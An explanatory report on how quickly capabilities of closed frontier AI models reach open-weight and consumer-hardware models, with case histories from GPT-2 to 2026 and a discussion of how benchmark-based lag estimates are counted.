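# How frontier AI capabilities spread from API access to open availability, and how long it takes

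## Access levels and how the lag is counted

AI capabilities usually spread in stages. A company first runs a new model on its own servers, and outsiders can use it only by sending requests. Months or years later, another developer publishes a model of similar ability for anyone to download. Eventually, a model that good is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. How long this takes matters to people who want the technology and to people who have to guard against its misuse, but the answer depends a good deal on what one counts.

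Competition mathematics provides a well-dated case. In July 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced that an unreleased version of Google's Gemini Deep Think had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for pre-university students, within the 4.5-hour time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators gave it 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score. On 1 August, Google's subscribers received a faster variant for $250 a month, which reached only bronze level in Google's internal tests, as *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (Willison, 2025) noted. The full model went to a group of mathematicians, according to a Google announcement that Willison (2025) quoted. OpenAI also had a gold-level model, but it called the model experimental and planned no public release of anything that good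 at mathematics for several months, the news site Maginative reported.

By December 2025 anyone could download a model with the same score. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives 35 points to a model called V3.2-Speciale. That model has 671 billion parameters (learned numbers), far too many for a laptop. In March 2026, eight months after the result from the model on Google's servers, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported 35 points in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* for an Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many. At four bits each, those parameters take up about 15 gigabytes, which a well-equipped laptop can hold. In November 2026 Willison wrote about running a model of nearly that size, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop.

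The scores are not equally reliable, though. One of Nvidia's own co-authors, an Olympiad gold medallist in 2015, marked most of its model's answers, and a language model marked the second problem, where the long coordinate geometry was hard for a person to check. The problems had also been public for eight months by then. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports that SU-01, another model of the same size, earns 21 points, a bronze medal, when it answers directly, and 35 only after much further search and self-correction. It also gives SU-01 35 points on the newer problems of the 2026 USA olympiad, ten more than gold required. So the small models' ability is probably real, but using it takes a lot of computation.

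### Weights, APIs and open models

All of these models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers gradually to improve the model's outputs. The finished numbers are called the model's weights, and they hold most of what the developer gets for the money spent on training. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Anyone with the weights, standard software and a big enough computer can run the model without the developer's help.

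A developer can sell access to a model without handing over its weights by keeping them on its own servers and offering an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through an API, an app or a licensed host. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

Many people call open-weight models "open source", but developers rarely publish the training data and code needed to rebuild them from scratch, and some attach restrictive licences. Whether people can download the weights seems to matter more than what the licence allows. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

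### The ladder of access

Bengio and colleagues sort models into seven levels of release, from fully closed to fully open with data and code, based on what the developer releases. Tracking how a capability spreads into general use also requires considering what the recipient needs to run it, which gives a scale of six access levels.

| Rung | Who can use it | Who can alter it | Who can monitor its use | Who can withdraw it |
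|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Selected partners | Staff and chosen outsiders | The developer | The developer | The developer, partner by partner |
| Public API | Anyone who pays and keeps to the terms | The developer; customers to a limited extent | The developer and its licensed hosts | The developer, for one account or for all |
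| Downloadable weights that need a server | Anyone who can buy or rent the machines, or pay a firm that has them | Anyone with a copy | Each hosting firm, for its own customers | Nobody; a host can close only its own service |
| Weights that fit consumer hardware | Anyone with a good personal computer | Anyone with a copy | Nobody | Nobody, though websites can make copies harder to find |
| Ambient availability | Most people, on hardware they already have | Anyone with a copy | Nobody | Nobody, and takedowns make no practical difference |

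A capability usually moves along this ladder through several models. Google kept its gold-medal model to itself and its chosen testers, while DeepSeek and Nvidia released models at the later rungs that matched its score. A developer on any of the first three rungs can switch off its own model, but this removes the capability only as long as nobody else has published an equivalent.

The boundaries between access levels are not always clear. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the August 2025 version of Deep Think as hosted without an API, so subscribers could type questions to it but could not build software on it. Some developers sell fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own examples) through an API, which lets customers change a model's behaviour without having access to its weights.

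Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how a model can move between access levels. Willison reported that Moonshot first offered it through a website and an API, with a promise to publish the weights by 27 July 2026. In October, *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) described an openly available workflow in which Kimi K3 got full marks on that year's Mathematical Olympiad. But the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, so most people who want to use it will go through a hosting firm. For the customer, this is much like using a closed model, because the host can log requests and ban accounts. But a banned customer can go to another host, or rent machines and run a private copy.

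Even that check is gone when the model runs on a personal computer. This is also much of the appeal, because users don't have to send confidential data to anyone.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

The developer permanently loses control of a model between the third rung and the fourth, a step that Özcan and colleagues say has "no undo button". Weights are an ordinary file, and each download is a complete copy that works without any connection to the developer. Hugging Face and GitHub, the sites where developers share models and code, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find someone who kept the file or posted it elsewhere.

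Flaws are also harder to fix in open-weight models. When the host of a closed model learns of a way around its safeguards, it can change the model on its servers, and every user gets the fix at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and products built on the old version keep the flaw. Users can also remove safeguards on purpose, by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples or deleting the code that filters its answers. Özcan and colleagues cite evidence that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it for another task.

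Precautions taken before release hold up better. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times more effective against later tampering than defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful abilities. A developer can also widen access in stages and watch for problems, which works only because the developer can reverse every stage before the model becomes downloadable.

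Theft of a model's weights would have a similar effect to release, but would probably be worse, because the thief could take a model that the developer thought too dangerous to publish. As of December 2025, no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed.

Open weights also let people with little money adapt a model to a minority language or to medical notes, and let outside researchers look for flaws. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may well outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. But a developer who misjudges this cannot undo the release.

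### What "diffusion" can mean

When people say that a capability has diffused, they may mean that it exists in open form, that people can afford to run it, or that people are using it. These milestones can be far apart in time.

A capability exists in the open once a single downloadable model has it. Whether people can afford to use it depends on the machine it needs and how much computation each answer takes. For example, SU-01's file fits on a laptop, but its gold-medal score requires a long search, which would be slow on a laptop. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, puts the usual lag between a frontier result and one on consumer hardware at a year or less. This finding also concerns what the hardware can run rather than how people use it.

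Use is harder to observe. Özcan and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025 and found that five were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. This suggests quick uptake, but only weakly, because one download may serve thousands of people or nobody. Many users also stay with closed models when an open one would do. The newsletter Interconnects follows open models closely, yet its writer still pays for the most capable closed model. AI use of any kind also varies widely by country. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

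Which of these matters depends on the concern. A single skilled attacker needs only a model that exists and enough money to use it. Claims about wages or schools require evidence that people are actually using the model.

### Counting the lag backward and forward

Most published figures for the lag are about existence, and analysts can count it in two directions.

One way to count the lag is to take an open-weight model and look back to when a closed model was first at least as good. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines this gap as D − T, where D is the release date of an open-weight model with score S and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more.

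One way to count the lag is to work forward from a closed model and measure how long an open-weight model took to match it. If the closed model came out on date C, and F is the first date on which an open-weight model scored at least as high, the lag is F − C. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counts forward when it says DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

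Four invented models are enough to make the two counts disagree.

| Model | Type | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closed | 1 January 2025 | 50 |
| B | Closed | 1 May 2025 | 60 |
| C | Closed | 1 July 2025 | 80 |
| D | Open-weight | 1 September 2025 | 60 |

Suppose today is 1 September 2026 and nothing better has appeared. The backward count has one entry, for D, which scored 60. B was the first closed model to reach that score, and it came out four months before D, so the lag is four months.

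The forward count has three entries. Open-weight models matched A after eight months and B after four. No open-weight model has yet matched C, which has been out for 14 months. Even if one did so tomorrow, the average wait would be nearly nine months.

C is missing from the backward count because that count starts from open-weight models, and none has reached 80. If one reaches 80 on 1 January 2027, its backward gap will be 18 months, and the published lag will jump from four months to 18, even though the actual lag will have been growing steadily since the summer of 2025. Statisticians call a case like C censored, meaning that the wait is known to exceed 14 months but its full length is not yet known. Leaving out such cases makes the average too short, since long waits are the most likely to be unfinished. A forward count is also too short if it averages only the finished waits, which here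 gives six months.

The same thing happens with real models. In June 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, which is the backward gap. yaroslavvb points out that this figure leaves out Claude Fable 5, which already scored 60, because no open-weight model had matched it.

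Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate had the same problem, because it averaged the distance between the open and closed lines only at scores that both had reached. Its May 2026 method avoids much of this problem. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. For the invented models, this method gives a lag of two months on the day D appears, because B was the best closed model until C arrived in July. A year later it gives 14 months, because no open model has matched C.

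Smaller choices also affect the measured lag. Epoch AI treats a statistical near-tie as a match, and requiring a strictly higher score would have lengthened its 2026 estimate from four months to six. The lag also depends on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. DeepSeek's Olympiad score came between four and five months after Google's announcement, but the public could not use the model Google had announced. Counting only released models would make the lag shorter. When companies hold back their best models, this method understates how far open models trail what those companies can do internally.

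A backward count is a fair way to measure how old the best downloadable capability is. Someone preparing for the spread of a new closed model needs the forward wait, which nobody yet knows for the newest models. Extending a backward trend into the future is a risky substitute. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* does this and predicts parity on the date in its title. Seven weeks before that date, Epoch AI still estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks.

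## Case histories from GPT-2 to 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue any text a user gave it. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a version about a twelfth of that size. It planned to release larger versions in stages while it studied the risks. It released the next one in May and began sharing bigger versions with chosen research partners. A half-size model followed on 20 August, and OpenAI said that day that nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2.

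Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, released a replication of GPT-2. They had adapted the code of a similar published model, collected web pages in the way OpenAI's paper described, and used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. As evidence that their model matched GPT-2, they reported that it predicted the words in several standard text collections about as well. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

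People who replicate a model don't always release it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also built a version of GPT-2 that summer and planned to release it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others. His version turned out to be weaker than the original.

### GPT-3 and the two-year wait

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI never published its weights. In June 2020 the company opened an API to applicants it approved, and it kept a waiting list until November 2021.

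EleutherAI, a volunteer group that met online, formed in July 2020 to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. In June 2021 it released GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that anyone could download and that did about as well as a GPT-3 version of similar size. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, followed in February 2022 but was still well short of the full GPT-3.

Meta matched GPT-3's full size in May 2022 with OPT-175B, which performed roughly as well as GPT-3 in Meta's own tests. But Meta gave the model's weights only to researchers who applied, and only for non-commercial work. Two months later, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers released BLOOM, which they had trained on a French public supercomputer. It was as large as GPT-3, and anyone could download it. However, BLOOM scored below the original GPT-3 in HELM, a comparison of many models that Stanford researchers ran later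 that year.

In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier tried to explain the delay. He used papers and announcements to work out who had trained models resembling GPT-3 and when, and he estimated the training costs. To count as "GPT-3-like", a model had to have a similar design and perform at least about as well, which ruled out GPT-NeoX. By his account, Meta was the first to report success in an open attempt to replicate GPT-3, 23 months after OpenAI's paper.

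Cottier thought the main obstacle had been computing power, followed by a shortage of engineers who could keep a training run going across hundreds of chips. A single run cost millions of dollars, which few academic groups could afford. Free software for large training runs, published research and donated computing sped up replication. He described a "diffusion cascade", in which each published tool, dataset or smaller model makes the next replication easier for groups that could not have started from nothing. OPT-175B fits this description because Meta also published its code and a logbook of what went wrong during training.

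Cost and skill don't explain the whole delay, because several organisations could have released an equivalent of GPT-3 well before Meta and BLOOM's makers did, but chose not to. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, in December 2020 and didn't announce it for a year. Naver in South Korea and AI21 Labs in Israel announced models of GPT-3's scale during 2021. None of the three companies published its model's weights.

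### DALL-E 2 and the LLaMA leak

Image generation spread much faster. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022 and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. From 22 August, anyone could download Stable Diffusion, which researchers in Munich and the company Runway had developed with computing paid for by the start-up Stability AI. It ran on a good gaming graphics card from the day of its release. Users could disable its filter for explicit images by editing a few lines of code.

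The wait was four and a half months, compared with about two years for GPT-3. This supports Cottier's explanation, because Stable Diffusion had only about a billion parameters and, according to Stability AI's founder, cost around $600,000 to train. But people mostly judged whether it matched by looking at the pictures, and a stricter test might have given a later date.

Text models reached home computers the following spring through a leak. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in sizes up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

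LLaMA shows why weights given out on request need their own category. The developer chooses who receives the file, but then depends on every recipient to keep it safe. OPT-175B and LLaMA were released on similar terms, and only LLaMA is known to have leaked widely. A list of releases can easily obscure the distinction between weights available on request and weights anyone can download. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) places LLaMA under February 2023 in its timeline of important open-weight models, when the public could not yet download it.

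The leak was also arguably the first time anyone could download a model clearly better than GPT-3. Meta reported that even the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests. By this standard, the wait was 33 months, ten months longer than if we count OPT-175B.

### GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than two weeks after the leak. Meta made Llama 2 freely downloadable that July, but SemiAnalysis later found it far behind even GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model at the time. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published on 23 July 2024, is usually considered the first open model to match GPT-4. Meta based its claim of a match on standard benchmarks and on people's blind preferences between answers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company was giving the model away because it did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend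 on a competitor's closed platform.

Other sources date the same release differently. SemiAnalysis says Llama 3.1 405B finally closed the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that DeepSeek V3 matched the newer GPT-4o in December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the Llama model 71 days behind the closed frontier, counting from GPT-4o's release. But its chart starts that same month, so it may not go back far enough to show an earlier closed model that Llama matched.

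The best-known case of an open model matching a closed one came six months after Llama 3.1. OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first widely used model that reasoned at length before answering, in September 2024, and the finished o1 in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which also reasoned at length. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics test, against 79.2% for o1, though o1 scored higher on graduate-level science questions.

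R1 was six weeks behind if counted from the finished o1, or 130 days behind if counted from o1-preview, as Raschka does. SemiAnalysis does not accept R1 as a match because it fell 12.1 points short on the firm's mix of reasoning tests. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

The longer estimate seems to better match how the models compared in general use. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, also puts DeepSeek roughly eight months behind at the time and gives several reasons why people thought the gap was smaller. Many compared the computing cost of one DeepSeek training run, about $6 million, with the whole budgets of American companies. DeepSeek's free app impressed new users by showing the model's reasoning, which OpenAI hid. R1 also came out just before a series of American releases, when DeepSeek looked closest. Training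 models to reason was still new and cheap, so a company with few chips could catch up on that skill more easily than it could later.

### Restricted and delayed releases in 2026

By 2026 some developers were restricting access to models because of their cyberattack capabilities. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but offered it only to selected organisations. Its access programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to help makers of critical infrastructure find and fix flaws in their software (Fortune, 2026). In June Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, with the same restrictions, and built a public model, Fable 5, on top of it.

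Open-weight models were clearly behind Mythos Preview that spring on some tests, but not all. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* lists scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, of 77.8% for Mythos Preview and 58.6% for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released the same month. The two were almost level on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, at 86.9% and 86.3%, so a comparison based only on that test would suggest that open-weight models had caught up within weeks.

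**Kimi K3.** Moonshot launched its next major model through its apps and API on 16 July, while it was still settling technical details with hosting firms and open-source maintainers (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*). It published the weights on 27 July, as promised (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*). For those 11 days, nobody outside Moonshot could inspect or alter the model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described America's lead as shrinking by the month, mainly because developers in blind tests preferred K3's web-page designs to those of every leading American model, but it warned that K3 had been available for only a few hours.

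Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. thezvi guessed that it was about six months behind, and at least four, partly because Moonshot had run every benchmark at the model's most expensive setting. He also judged it solidly behind Mythos Preview. A week after the launch, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 was far below the top American models in a joint British and American test of hacking ability. K3 did, however, outscore Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis mix of coding and research tasks, although SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for daily work.

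**GLM-5.3.** Another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced this model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety tests and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June, and made all the improvements in post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to carry out tasks. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company acknowledged that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up this training. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a consultancy on AI safety in China, believed that no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights.

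Z.ai also planned to restrict the most sensitive features for building attacks to vetted security partners, a rule it could enforce only on its own servers. The weights came out before the end of August, and the model card later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. In October, Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on the Firefox browser, so the safety work had not removed that ability. Two weeks also gave others little time to prepare, compared with the nine months OpenAI took with GPT-2.

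**A match for Mythos Preview.** By December 2026 an open-weight model had probably caught up with Mythos Preview at hacking, though the evidence is indirect. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, again through its API first, and published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights.

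The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the model on simulated company networks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do about as well as Mythos 5 on three new networks. Neither model got through the hardest network. If Mythos 5 is at least as good as the Preview version it replaced, K3.1 Pro had also matched Mythos Preview, just under seven months after Anthropic announced it.

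That inference is reasonable but rests on few attempts. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) noted that on one network K3.1 Pro finished three of ten runs and Mythos 5 finished two. A difference of one run could easily be chance, and the test covered only hacking. Raschka's figures offer some support for general ability, since they put K3.1 Pro above Fable 5, the public model built on Mythos 5. But he includes closed models only if the public can use them, so his comparison omits Mythos Preview.

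### The cases compared

The table counts from the first announcement or closed release to the day the weights became available.

| Capability | First closed access | First open-weight match | Months between | Basis of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | February 2019, OpenAI staff only | Gokaslan and Cohen's copy, August 2019 | 6 | Similar accuracy at predicting text |
| GPT-3, small version | June 2020, API | GPT-J, June 2021 | 12 | Benchmarks |
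| GPT-3, full size | June 2020, API | OPT-175B, May 2022, on request only | 23 | Meta's benchmarks |
| | | LLaMA, March 2023, leaked | 33 | Meta's benchmarks |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022, waiting list | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4.5 | Mostly users' impressions |
| GPT-4 | March 2023, subscription and API | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 | Meta's benchmarks and blind preferences |
| GPT-4o | May 2024, public | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 7 | SemiAnalysis's mix of tests |
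| o1-preview | September 2024, subscription and API | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 | DeepSeek's benchmarks |
| | | R1 update, May 2025 | 8.5 | SemiAnalysis's mix of tests |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025, public | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 5 | SemiAnalysis's mix of tests |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025, public | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 | SemiAnalysis's mix of tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, selected partners | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 (probable) | 7 | Inferred from AISI's test against Mythos 5 |

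These histories are good evidence of who did what, in which order and with whose computers. They also show motives, which benchmarks cannot measure. EleutherAI wanted an open GPT-3 on principle, Meta had a commercial reason to give Llama away, and DeepMind could have published a GPT-3 rival but kept it private.

These case histories are much weaker evidence of how long the next wait will be. Developers judged several of the matches themselves, using tests they had picked. A model can also be called a match when it scores slightly lower. SemiAnalysis, for example, called DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o equal after giving them 94.1 and 95.5 points.

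People also remember successful open releases better than disappointing ones. thezvi counts ten Chinese releases and other events between R1 and Kimi K3 that could have set off another panic about America's lead, and most of them are now obscure. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which disappointed people in 2025, seldom appears in accounts of open models catching up. Open models also look closer to the frontier when the gap is measured on release day. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind by Raschka's count when Moonshot published its weights, and 93 days behind a month later.

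The choice of cases can even produce a trend. SemiAnalysis argues that the wait for an open model to match a frontier model has halved with each generation, from about 17 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.5 for o1-preview and 4.8 for Claude Opus 4.5. It chose these models because it considers each the start of a new era. For two other models it dated, which it doesn't put in that group, the wait fell only from seven months for GPT-4o to six for GPT-5.2.

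## General benchmarks: how many months open-weight models trail

Researchers can largely avoid the problem of hand-picked cases by combining many benchmarks (standard tests) and comparing every model with enough results. On most of these combined scales, the best open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 were two to six months behind the best closed ones. The lag was often longer on tests with secret questions.

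### Putting different tests on one scale

Few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks. Researchers drop a benchmark once every new model does well on it, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have none in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by "stitching" separate benchmarks together, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method draws on item-response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different exams.

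It gives each model an ability, C, and each test a difficulty, D. The model's expected score on the test is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and values of a that best fit all the known scores at once.

Suppose an old model took only an easy test and scored 50%, while a new model took only a hard test and scored 73%. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. If a is 1 for both tests, the third model's ability is two units above the easy test's difficulty and equal to the hard test's. The old model is therefore two units below the third model, and the new model is one unit above it. The new model is three units ahead of the old one, although they never took the same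 test.

The formula only determines differences between abilities, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). That paper lists five kinds of test in the index: coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. The two models came out nearly 14 months apart, so a month of progress at the frontier corresponds to about 1.5 points. This conversion makes sense only if ability rises steadily. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that it rose in a roughly straight line, even though the method doesn't use release dates.

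The scores are still imprecise. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5, the basic version of the leading closed model, scored 158.2, which is within that range.

### Lags on the combined indices

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it rounded down to three in its headline. The 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The lag varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 came out, but Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

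Epoch AI repeated the analysis for January to May 2026 and estimated a lag of four months, or 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11 points. This does not show that the lag had grown, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch AI had changed its method between the two estimates.

The new method also makes it fairly easy for an open model to count as having caught up. Epoch AI drew random samples of its test scores, recalculated the index for each sample, and counted the open model as a match if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. An open model that is probably worse can therefore still count as a match, especially when it has few test scores and its index score is uncertain. The four-month estimate is probably low, since an eight-point gap at 1.5 points a month comes to a little over five months, and the estimate that doesn't count near-ties as matches is six.

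Missing results can also make the gap look too large. In October 2025, the best open model with a score was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, at 139.6, more than ten points below GPT-5. Epoch AI warned that this probably overstated the gap because it had too few results for newer open models. By May 2026, it had scored one of them, the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3, at 145.8, about four points below GPT-5.

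Another widely used scale is the Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests and is run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. From the 324 open-weight models on the index, yaroslavvb took the 23 that beat every earlier open model and calculated how far behind each one was on release. The lags ranged from 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, to 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

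Artificial Analysis occasionally changes the tests in its index, so scores from different versions are not comparable. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, April 2026) reports scores of 54 for Kimi K2.6 and 60 for GPT-5.5. On the version in use by June, GLM-5.2 scored only 51 but was the best open model yet.

Raschka compared models over a longer period using the firm's Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was about six months behind. A company that used open-weight models but refused Chinese ones would therefore have been about three months further behind.

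SemiAnalysis thinks it is a mistake to measure models from every period with the same tests, so it divides the years since 2022 into three eras and uses different tests for each. The tests for the first era covered school mathematics, short programming problems and general knowledge. SemiAnalysis sets the best result in each era to 100 and averages the scores, which gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7 and Llama 2 39.9. It did most of the testing itself, running the open models on software and hardware from the time of their release, so scores within an era are more comparable than developers' own claims. But the lags in different eras are based on different skills, so a shorter lag in the latest era might only mean that its skills are easier to copy.

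### One model, several lags

The number of months by which open-weight models trail can depend heavily on how the lag is counted. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, against 60 for Claude Fable 5, which had come out only about a week earlier.

| What is counted | Result in mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Backward from GLM-5.2 to the first closed model as good | 3.4 months |
| Forward from GPT-5.4 to the first open match | 3.4 months |
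| Forward from Fable 5 to the first open match | Unfinished after about a week |
| Points behind the best closed model | 9 |
| Forward from GPT-5.2 to GLM-5.2, on SemiAnalysis's tests | 6 months |

The first two counts agree because they use the same two models. A forecast of 3.4 months for Fable 5 would have been slightly too short. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows the best open model still two points behind Fable 5 on 1 September, nearly three months after Fable 5's release. By 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index that Raschka uses. Open models therefore probably took between three and five months to catch up, although the two dates come from different indices.

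### Public and private tests

Because the questions in a public benchmark are published, they can end up in a model's training data by accident, and a developer can write thousands of practice tasks that resemble them. A high score on a private benchmark is more likely to reflect general ability because its questions are unpublished.

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. It measured the time between the first closed model crossing a score threshold and the first open model doing so. Most tests had a threshold at every five percentage points, which produced about 110 measurements of the lag in total.

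WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, gives one example of the difference. Raschka counts DeepSeek-R1 as having matched o1-preview, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* reports that on WeirdML neither R1 nor its May 2025 update caught up with OpenAI's o1 models. Eleven months after o1-preview came out, three newer Chinese models had roughly matched DeepSeek, but no open model had matched o1-preview on WeirdML.

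Epoch AI got a similar result with a test that few developers are likely to have trained for. It took 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture during assembly and asked models about them. To find a mistake, such as a bracket facing the wrong way, a model has to work out a three-dimensional structure from a flat image and compare it with the correct one (gen-ai.news, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up*, 2026). The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind. With only 60 photographs, chance could easily move a score by five percentage points, which is about a month of progress at that rate.

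Lag estimates from private tests also have flaws, some of which make open models look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting firms that promise not to store data, and some of these firms run the models slightly wrong. Several private tests have also partly leaked. OpenAI had access to many questions from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, and testers had to send another private test's questions to closed models through APIs. If this exposure raised the closed models' scores, those models crossed the thresholds too early and the measured lag is too long.

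Even so, these problems don't seem large enough to explain the whole difference between public and private tests. Epoch AI also says open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. It lists this as a reason its four-month figure may be too low.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Evidence | Date or period | Lag in months | Type of count |
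|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 | Average across scores that both sides had reached |
| Epoch AI, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 without near-ties | Daily average |
| 17 benchmarks, public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 | Score thresholds |
| 17 benchmarks, private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 | Score thresholds |
| yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index | June 2026 | 3.4 | Backward, on release day |
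| SemiAnalysis, own test runs | November 2025 to June 2026 | 4.8 and 6 | Forward, from two chosen models |
| Epoch AI, furniture test | September 2026 | About 7 | One test |
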